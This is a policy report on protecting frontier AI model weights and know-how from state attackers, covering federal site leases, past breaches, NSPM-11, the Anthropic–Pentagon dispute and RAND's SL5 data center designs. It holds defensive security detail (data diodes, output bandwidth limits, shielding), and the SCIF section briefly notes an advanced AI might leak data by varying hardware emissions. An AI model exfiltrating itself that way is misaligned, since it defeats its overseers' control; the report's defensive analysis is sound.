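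Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that people are among the most common routes of attack, and proposed that the government help screen AI staff who have access to sensitive systems. Screening would depend on a person's access, so it could cover engineers in San Francisco as well as technicians at a federal site.

### Who would guard a leased parcel

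The Department of Energy's (DOE's) nuclear sites have armed guards, known as protective forces, who mostly work for contractors. No published lease term commits them to defending a private tenant. Oak Ridge tenants get no government services unless they negotiate for them, and guarding would presumably count as one. Under DOE's terms, the tenant would pay for any fence DOE considered necessary, and DOE would have to approve its type. DOE could still enter the fenced area without notice in an emergency.

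Some of the terms do concern security. DOE said that construction would have to meet its security requirements, and it prohibited structures and activities that would harm the security of the wider site. These rules address dangers to DOE, so a tenant could obey all of them and still have weak defenses of its own.

Tenants at the other sites would presumably pay for their own guards too. According to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*, private partners would be responsible for operating the data centers at Savannah River, and guards are an operating cost.

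Location matters as much as payment. Both Oak Ridge areas are outside the laboratory's fence, though federal guards may drive past one of them on nearby patrol roads. NNSA identified ten tracts at Savannah River totaling 3,103 acres, less than 2 percent of the complex. A tenant on one of these tracts could benefit from controls at the outer boundary, but the armed guards mainly protect nuclear material in other buildings.

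If intruders cut the fence of a leased data center at Oak Ridge, the tenant's own guards would respond, as they would at a commercial site. The tenant's agreement would determine whether federal guards also came, how fast, and with what authority over private property. The tenant should have that agreement in place before it moves any model weights in. Without one, the leased land would give it little more physical protection than private land.

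### How federal sites have fared

Federal guards have failed to keep intruders away from a far more sensitive building than any data center. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the uranium storehouse, where they painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the outside wall.

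The alarms worked, but people responded poorly, according to the DOE inspector general's report on the break-in, *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012). Frequent false alarms had made the guards complacent, and they responded slowly. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. An important camera had been broken for about six months. One contractor ran the plant and maintained the security equipment, while another employed the guards, and the inspector general criticized how the government managed these contracts.

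The activists' intrusion shows that expensive barriers quickly lose their value when nobody repairs the cameras or believes the alarms. It doesn't show that a thief could have taken uranium, because the activists never got inside the storehouse. A leased data center could split responsibility in the same way, with the tenant responsible for the sensors and DOE for the guards.

The next well-known breach came over a network. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and reached NNSA along with many other organizations. Microsoft had released fixes earlier that month, but they were incomplete and the attackers got around them. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. DOE said the attack affected only a very small number of its systems and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which didn't have the flaws.

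In October 2025 the trade publication CSO reported that a foreign attacker had used SharePoint flaws to enter the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Fences and armed guards could not have stopped this intrusion. The attacker got into office networks, but no public evidence shows that it reached the isolated networks that hold nuclear weapons secrets. Isolation may therefore have protected those networks after the office defenses failed. The lack of public evidence is only weak support for this, however, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

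Nuclear sites also have an easier task than AI developers because they can lock uranium away and rarely touch it, whereas a developer earns money only when its models run. Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority operations by the most capable states. If that is still true, a developer can't reach SL5 just by moving into a federal building.

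### Attacks that begin at an office

Moving all of a developer's models to a federal site would not stop hackers from entering the company's business systems through a supplier's software. There they could reach salary records, which might suggest whom to bribe, and internal messages, in which staff discuss research. Whether they could go on to reach the weights would depend on how well the network design separates the business systems from the models.

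A federal site would do little to stop an employee from hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Guards at the site might search for such devices, but executives meet at headquarters. The company could search its own conference rooms for far less than the cost of a new campus.

### Know-how that no single building can hold

A recorder in a conference room can capture know-how, though not model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to this know-how, which they call algorithmic insights, drawing on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with techniques two years behind the leader's would need roughly eight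 times as much computing power to match the leader.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only that one model. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state such as China has all three, so techniques may be worth more to it than any single set of weights.

Techniques are also much harder to protect than weights. The same technique may exist in code on laptops, a design document, a slide for executives and the memories of dozens of researchers. Workshop participants pointed out that someone could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

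Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of stealing insights. Six are specific to know-how, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and recruiting former employees. The experts were most concerned about human spying. They also rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, because those methods depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

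The main defense is compartmentalization: each person learns only the secrets their work requires. At modest levels of protection, a team stops sharing sensitive research with the whole company. At higher levels, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts travel and remote work. At the highest level, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Staff would need government clearances or an equivalent, would do all their work on sensitive techniques in approved secure places, and might live on site.

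A developer that wanted to keep its know-how in one building would have to keep its researchers there too. It might need several hardened buildings, one for each compartment, which would make it hard for researchers who combine ideas from different areas to do their jobs. Some of the experts with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential for defending against states.

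A protected data center would still help a little to keep a developer's techniques secret, because a thief can sometimes work them out from stolen weights. But if Anthropic or OpenAI moved only its training cluster to a DOE site, most of its know-how would stay in city offices, where a spy could look for it without having to get past the site's guards.

### Whether concentration creates a better target

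Putting several developers on a few federal sites could make spying easier. DOE has disclosed where the sites are, which companies will develop them and how much power they will use. A foreign intelligence service could start recruiting guards and electricians years before the first chips arrive.

A federal site's known address adds little risk, because large campuses are already visible. Nobody can hide a gigawatt data center from satellites, and power contracts and building permits would reveal its location anyway. Concentration remains a concern, because a spy who gets into a shared site may find the models of several companies there.

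Attackers can also spread their costs over several targets. For the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop, RAND assumes about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state will be more willing to spend that much if one success yields three models. It can also reuse a recruited contractor or an implant in the cooling system. But three companies can share one counterintelligence team and one well-trained guard force, which might be better than any of them would pay for alone.

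Suppose, for illustration, that three developers at separate sites each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent, and the chance that all three developers' weights are stolen is 0.1 percent. Now suppose they move to a shared site with a 5 percent chance of a break-in that exposes all three sets of weights. The chance of at least one theft falls to 5 percent, but the chance that all three are stolen rises to 5 percent.

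In this example, the shared site looks better against theft, since stealing one frontier model might give a foreign state most of what it wants. Separate sites look better against sabotage, because a country can recover from one ruined training run if two other developers are still working, while an attack on a shared site could stop all three at once. Giving each developer its own building, network and maintenance crew at the shared site would reduce that danger but give up some of the savings from sharing. The example covers only the copies of the weights at the sites, and spies could still look for copies elsewhere.

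In a war, concentrating AI facilities at a few sites would also make them easier to attack physically. RAND mentions the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine as a sign of what could happen to AI facilities if models became strategically important. Fences and guards cannot stop missiles, and some DOE sites already hold nuclear material that an enemy might want to destroy. A data center could also endanger its host site. Building one that uses a gigawatt of power brings years of deliveries and many temporary workers, and at Savannah River they would arrive at a complex that handles tritium for nuclear weapons.

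## Secure computing for defense and intelligence agencies

The government's plans for its own AI computers, unlike the Energy Department's leases, are largely about espionage. Under these plans, military and intelligence agencies would run commercial models on classified data in data centers built to resist attacks by foreign states. This matters to frontier developers because an agency that runs a model on an isolated network needs its own copy of the weights and will want to guard it along with its own secrets.

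### The AI Action Plan's high-security data centers

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short section on high-security data centers. It says that AI is already good at processing raw intelligence, so agencies will probably use it with some of the government's most sensitive data, and the data centers that run these models must therefore resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's description of the attackers that SL5 should stop, although the section doesn't mention RAND's levels.

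The plan calls for new technical standards for such data centers. It assigns the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, the successor to NIST's AI Safety Institute. They are supposed to work with industry and federally funded research centers. NIST has since produced a draft. The plan also recommends that agencies make more use of classified computing environments that can run AI at scale, but it names no lead agency, budget, deadline or number of buildings for this.

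The section covers data centers where agencies deploy models for inference, but not the clusters where developers train them. Another part of the plan recommends that the government help developers defend themselves against hackers and insiders. A third part, on permits, recommends opening federal land to data centers, and its security advice is mostly about keeping out foreign adversaries' equipment and software. The administration therefore treated secure computing for agencies and land for private developers as separate programs from the start.

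The plan recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. In a major war, the military might therefore run urgent work in ordinary commercial data centers, with whatever security the companies had built by then. This gives the government its own reason to care how well those data centers can resist an attack.

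### The computing roadmap in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, sets policy for AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject and gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to write a roadmap for getting these agencies enough advanced computing. They had to coordinate with the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA).

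According to the memorandum, the roadmap should include new AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements", large enough to run the next generation of AI systems. The memorandum doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who would own the facilities. An agency could meet the memorandum's terms with a new government building, a commercial cloud region or a room full of chips at a national laboratory.

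The roadmap should also include an "AI test range", presumably a place to test AI systems on national security tasks before anyone depends on them. The memorandum does not specify whether this would be a physical site. The AI Action Plan had earlier proposed a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems at the Defense Department, so the range could consist mostly of software. If the range held models from several companies for comparison, a spy who got in could steal more than one.

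NSPM-11 also gave the agencies 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" accessible from several separately secured networks. If these exchanges include commercial models as well as the government's own, copies of the same weights might be stored on several classified networks, each with its own administrators.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a companion memorandum signed the same month, covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. It ordered a report within 90 days on Secret and Top Secret cloud computing for civilian agencies, and required the drafters to coordinate it with the NSPM-11 roadmap. The administration therefore seems to expect commercial clouds to supply part of the capacity.

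The roadmap was due on September 3, 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of it. That is weak evidence that officials missed the deadline, because they could have delivered a classified document. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex.

### What Congress has funded

NSPM-11 makes the roadmap provision "subject to the availability of appropriations", and its closing section applies the same limit to the whole memorandum. A president can order officials to plan a facility, but they need money from Congress to build it. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of high-security computing, which overstates an order to write a plan.

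Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but in mid-November the defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. It adds almost $92 billion to the president's discretionary request, for priorities such as munitions, drones, air defense and shipbuilding. AI computing is not on that list, which the committee did not present as complete.

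It is therefore unclear whether Congress has funded any of the facilities or the test range. Some of the funding may not be public, since much intelligence spending is classified. If Congress passes a stopgap bill instead of a full budget, agencies generally can't use the money to start new projects.

Even after Congress approves money, the government can take a long time to build with it. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that almost a year after Congress passed a large package of one-time defense money in 2025, the government had committed only half of it. The committee wanted steady annual funding instead. A secure data center would also need annual funding, because guards, electricity and replacement chips would remain expenses long after it opened.

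Congress has also shown some caution about private data centers on military land. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reported that the House defense spending bill had gained language requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations. The provision concerns the leasing of bases and would not fund any computers.

### Where agencies run commercial models today

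A chatbot normally runs in the developer's data centers and sends its answers over the internet. A classified network has no connection to the internet, so an agency that wants the same model has to run it on computers inside the network. Someone must bring in the weights, usually many terabytes, and repeat the transfer for every new version. The developer's staff can't log in from their office to fix a problem or see what users ask.

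Most of this capacity belongs to cloud companies. Since 2014, Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud region for the intelligence agencies in a group of data centers cut off from its public cloud. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for federal agencies. The plan adds nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, with construction starting in 2026. If Amazon builds all of it, the added capacity will be somewhat larger than that of the data center Amentum proposed for Savannah River.

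In November 2024 the software company Palantir began offering Anthropic's Claude to defense and intelligence agencies in an accredited cloud environment hosted by Amazon. Amazon ran the machines, Palantir ran the software around the model, and Anthropic supplied the weights, so all three companies had a part in protecting that copy of the model. According to the White House, the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, so the number of such copies has probably grown.

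In June 2026, NNSA and Amazon launched a cloud for the nuclear weapons complex to process data classified as Secret/Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud authorized to process such data across all of NNSA, and it connects the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites. It will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. These projects may involve commercial models, but NNSA did not specify whether the cloud holds any model weights.

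DOE's laboratories also have supercomputers that the government owns and contractors operate. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, could use it too. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. This is the closest existing arrangement to keeping a frontier model at a secure federal site, since the weights are on a government machine at a laboratory that has long guarded bomb designs.

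NNSA (2026) plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Demand for such machines is likely to rise. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects in the $5 billion program, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel. There are also plans for AI data centers at Los Alamos and Sandia, and their ownership would affect who could use them. A private owner under a site lease could rent the computers to anyone the lease allowed, while a government owner could reserve them for the laboratories.

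| Capacity | Who owns the computers | Commercial model weights inside |
|---|---|---|
| Classified regions of commercial clouds | The cloud company | Yes, wherever an agency runs a commercial model |
| NNSA's classified cloud | Apparently Amazon | Unknown |
| Venado at Los Alamos | The government | Yes, OpenAI's |
| Mission and Vision, planned at Los Alamos | The government | Unknown |
| AI data centers planned at Los Alamos and Sandia | Depends on the contracts | Unknown |

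The government thus owns only a small part of the computing that its agencies need. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two short essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses the consequences. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, described the United States as a large customer for a technology it did not design and cannot copy. In his view, the government can't outbuild the leading companies, so it tries to influence them through contracts, security partnerships and competition among suppliers.

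### What reaches the developers

A classified facility guards one copy of a developer's model weights. This copy is probably the hardest for an outside hacker to reach, but government staff and contractors whom the developer didn't choose can access it.

Deploying a model in a classified facility gives the developer another copy to protect. In the earlier example, the training cluster and the other copies together carried a 19 percent risk of theft. If the developer adds a copy in a classified facility where the chance of theft is only 1 percent, and the risks are independent, the total rises to about 19.8 percent. Even a perfectly secure facility would leave the total at 19 percent, because a thief could still try to steal the older copies.

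A secure copy of a model would reduce the developer's total risk only if it replaced a weaker copy, or if the work taught the developer to protect its other copies better. An agency could switch from a commercial service to a classified one, but the developer would still need the commercial service for its other customers. The benefit to developers therefore depends mostly on what they learn.

AI developers can learn a good deal from accreditation. Before a system may handle classified data, an official has to review its defenses and accept the remaining risk. The developer and its partners have to document who can log in, how updates enter the network, what the system records, and how staff respond to a breach. They also have to make the model work without a connection to the developer. RAND asks for isolated storage at SL4 and above, and a developer that has already run a model on an isolated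 network should find that easier to build.

The lessons don't transfer perfectly. Accreditation exists mainly to keep government data from leaking, and a system that does this well might still give many administrators access to the model weights. Running a finished model is also much simpler than training one. During training, researchers change code every day, compare experiments and move snapshots around the cluster, and an accredited network that takes weeks to approve new software would slow them badly.

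Developers also earn money from defense contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). At IFP's figure of $45,000 per H100 chip, that would build a data center with about 4,400 chips, far too few to train a frontier model today. It could pay for a lot of security work, but the Pentagon is paying for a product, and the company may spend its profit on anything.

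Training runs, researchers' copies and the commercial service all stay outside the agencies' secure systems, and the agencies' demand for new models means more transfers of weights. NSPM-11 calls for national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay" and orders agencies to close the gap between their models and the public's. Each new version starts in the developer's less protected environment, where a spy could steal it before the agencies receive it.

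### The condition on control

The agencies' protection comes with a condition that affects how a developer can protect or change its own model. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They can enforce both requirements "through contractual clauses or other means".

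The condition's effect depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can always switch it off, and a contract can only make this unlawful or expensive. On an isolated network, the developer has no remote switch, but it could still train the model to refuse certain requests, stop delivering new versions, or sell the model under terms that forbid some uses. NSPM-11 doesn't specify which of these count as a capability to prevent use.

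A vendor's remote connection can give a thief a way in, as in the Target break-in. If the developer has no access to the agency's system, a hacker who takes over the developer's network can't use it to reach that system. But the developer also can't check whether someone is copying the model's weights.

Suppose a developer discovers that a supplier has tampered with software the developer uses everywhere. It could shut down the affected machines in its own cluster within minutes, but in an agency's facility it would have to warn an official, who would decide what to do. The official might keep the machines running because a military operation mattered more than the danger to the weights, and that could well be the right decision for the country.

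The memorandum enforces the condition by requiring the agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may set up waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. A company that lost its place on a classified network could therefore still receive warnings about spies under a waiver.

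### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule responds, at least in part, to a dispute that predates NSPM-11. The Defense Department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

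The following dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

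The government also acted beyond the department's own systems, telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and forbidding defense contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the record the government submitted to justify them "slim".

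The Pentagon argues that if a supplier keeps a say over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure that the model will work in combat. Two of the three appeals judges seemed sympathetic at the hearing in May. They suggested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the label. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but thought that limits kept by a vendor of essential AI create too much uncertainty for military operations.

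Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accused the administration of punishing it for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability, because it feared that a constrained model would fail during an operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different supply chain risk laws (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect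 of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

The Washington court had already given the Pentagon's judgment considerable weight in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. The majority's later ruling gives the department broad discretion in choosing its suppliers, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible or how likely Claude was to fail in battle.

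On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also warned that others could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. No public sign of a decision on the request had appeared by early December.

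The case is only a partial test of the new condition, because the two sides argued more about permitted uses than about an off switch. Nguyen distinguished who controls a deployed system from what the government may lawfully do with it. He thought the memorandum gave the government control but left open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides the limits on use. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

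The removal order shows the risk a developer would take by depending on a protected federal facility. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but it could keep training and selling Claude because it did both on computers outside the Pentagon's control. If its main training cluster had been inside a government facility, the dispute might have stopped its research. A careful developer will therefore want to keep enough computing elsewhere to survive such a dispute, and will still need to protect the weights on those machines.

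## Designing a data center that can withstand state attackers

A developer that keeps its main cluster out of the government's hands has to secure the building itself. RAND's 2024 report listed measures for doing so but did not specify how the parts of a data center should fit together. Two designs from 2026 are more specific. RAND described a data center that only runs finished models, and the SL5 task force, which Thiergart co-leads, drafted a standard that also covers training.

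### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) presents a strategy for inference-only data centers that protect the model at SL5. The design starts by partitioning the system. On an ordinary server, the program that reads customers' requests may share a machine with the model weights, so a flaw in the program can give an attacker access to the weights. A partitioned system puts the two on separate hardware, and the part exposed to the outside holds nothing worth stealing.

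Data moves between the parts through data diodes, devices whose hardware can send data in only one direction. A common design runs an optical fiber from a box with a light source but no sensor to a box with a sensor but no light source. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so in software, so an attacker who finds a flaw can rewrite its rules, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026).

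The same paper cites two computer security models. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, secrets stay secret if information can't leave the system that holds them, even after an attacker has taken over that system. A diode that points inward therefore protects secrets. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems can't corrupt a trusted one that receives nothing from them, so a diode that points outward protects against tampering.

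An inference service can't fully block data from entering or leaving, because it has to receive questions and send answers. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application for linking networks with different levels of secrecy, describes a compromise in which one diode carries incoming data and another carries outgoing data. An attacker who controlled the model's computers could still steal the weights by hiding pieces of them in the answers. But data can enter at only one point and leave at only one other, so the designers can put a filter at each. Security then depends heavily on how hard the filters are to break.

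RAND's approach is to keep such components small and prove that they work. Every feature in a program can introduce a flaw, so the design includes only what the job needs. In a March talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) reported that starting with general-purpose machines and adding controls "has limited upside". They instead started with the losses they wanted to prevent, wrote out each step of the data center's work, and removed every step and feature it didn't need. They came to see the building as a factory, with a few materials going in and one product coming out. Comer works at RAND, and their choices closely match the limits of RAND's design.

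RAND wants formal methods for the most critical parts, meaning mathematical proofs that a program or circuit meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every input. In the past, few projects could spare the labor this required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But on October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

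Cheaper proofs make RAND's design more practical than it was in August. An operator could afford to verify larger components and to verify them again after every change. It wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because a separate program checks each one. People still have to check that the specification rules out the right things. One of the new results shows that certain single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful but falls far short of showing that no answer can carry stolen weights.

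### One question's way in and out

Suppose an emergency agency uses such a facility during a flood, and an official asks the model which of several hospitals to evacuate first. This hypothetical facility has a limit on output taken from the SL5 standard.

The official's computer puts the question and the hospital data into a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length, and sends them through the incoming diode. No confirmation can come back along that line, so the computer sends several copies in case some arrive damaged. Inside, a small intake machine checks the format and discards anything that doesn't fit. It can't detect malicious questions that are correctly formatted, but it can make sure only text gets through.

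The text passes through another one-way link to the computers that hold the weights. These run one fixed program, which turns the text into an answer. They have no web browser, no access to the agency's files and no way to install anything. The answer goes to an outgoing machine, which checks its format, counts its length against a quota and sends it through the outgoing diode. The official may read it some minutes later, and any follow-up question has to go through the same steps.

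### What the operator gives up

RAND lists the main limits as restricted connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young also chose custom equipment, as few people on site as possible, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions.

Losing connectivity rules out much of what customers now pay for. An AI agent that searches the web, runs programs and edits a company's files may need thousands of exchanges with outside systems to finish one task. The model in the flood example can use only what the official sends it.

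When software is frozen, a newly discovered flaw remains until the operator approves and delivers a patch. The flaw is less dangerous than it would be on a system connected to the internet, because an attacker would first have to get something harmful past the intake filter. A new version of the model would presumably arrive on a storage device, under guard.

Restricted access slows repairs. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. An inference facility can leave broken machines switched off until the next scheduled visit and handle fewer requests in the meantime.

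RAND accepts that few users could work under these restrictions, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Like the agencies' classified copies of models, the design would not cover the developer's commercial service.

RAND also says that such a facility can be built today with proven technology, though it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps. The weakest part may be the chips. Many recent ones offer a "trusted execution environment", an isolated area that hides data from the rest of the computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how a company could use this technology to protect both weights and customers' data during inference. This would require much less isolation. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, these environments can't be expected to withstand sustained attacks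 by the most capable adversaries. The agenda proposes a new device called a "secure weight module", which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case.

RAND's claim could hold even if today's chips are weak. Its design keeps strangers away from the chips and prevents users from loading programs onto them, so the chips are exposed to fewer attacks. Having professional attackers try to break a prototype would provide much better evidence than either document.

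### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has a much broader scope than RAND's inference design, covering several sites, research offices, suppliers and staff. It is a preliminary draft, dated March and released as a paper in May. Its 43 controls, grouped in ten families, are written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that federal agencies and many companies use. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't mean that their companies endorse the result.

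The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, chip features and a vetting program. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and thinks companies have to start now to keep that option. It has in mind a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so withholding the model from customers would cost it less than it would today.

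The core of the design is a network with no outside connections, used for research, training and internal work. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for any computer that handles the protected weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one facility and run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave.

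Like RAND's SL4, the draft uses hardware to limit outgoing data, and it applies the limit to the line out of each enclave. If the weights fill *W* bytes and stealing them must take at least *T* seconds, the limit is 8*W*/*T* bits per second. For a ten-terabyte model and a one-year minimum, the limit is about 2.5 megabits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, the line could still carry about 80,000 tokens of answers per second, plenty for an agency or a research team. A thief would need the entire line to finish in a year, so users would notice that they had stopped receiving answers.

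A thief could steal the model faster than calculated by first storing each of its numbers less precisely. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size would cut the time from a year to three months. The limit also works badly for a mass-market product. Serving a hundred million people who each read a thousand tokens a day would take about 15 such enclaves, and an attacker inside all 15 could take a different part of the model from each and finish in under a month. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the actual limit, and suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

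The chips have to protect the weights even from the server they sit in. They must encrypt their links to one another, run only signed code and block the server from reading their memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, according to the draft, because their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor and Nvidia's security claims don't cover physical attacks. A developer has to ask for such features before the chip design is final, so it has to start negotiating years before it needs SL5.

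### SCIF rules without a government inspector

A SCIF follows the ICD 705 construction rules, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a large part of these rules and replace the parts that only a government can carry out. Their version covers protected models and secrets instead of classified information, and it uses a company scale of trust, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, instead of security clearances. The company's chief security officer or the site's security manager accredits the building.

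The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area form one continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. The alarm rules require a response within five minutes where secrets are kept in the open and within 15 minutes where they are locked away.

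Some of the rules are stricter than those for an ordinary SCIF. Cables that carry traffic from an enclave out of the protected area need hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. Racks that hold protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion, partly because an advanced AI might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

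A developer that fears only the theft of its weights can follow fewer of the rules than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of know-how. The task force hasn't settled whether racks need the full shielding, or whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building. Both choices could greatly change the cost.

Self-accreditation is a weakness because a security chief who refused to approve a finished data center would be holding up a project worth billions of dollars at the company that pays their salary. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's own certificate gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's.

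According to the draft, companies will probably also need the government's help to vet staff. A company can ask employees to fill in a form modeled on the one for federal clearances, interview their references and rescreen SenL-5 staff every 13 months. But it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and privacy laws in states such as California may restrict how it monitors people. The draft suggests classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority as possible remedies.

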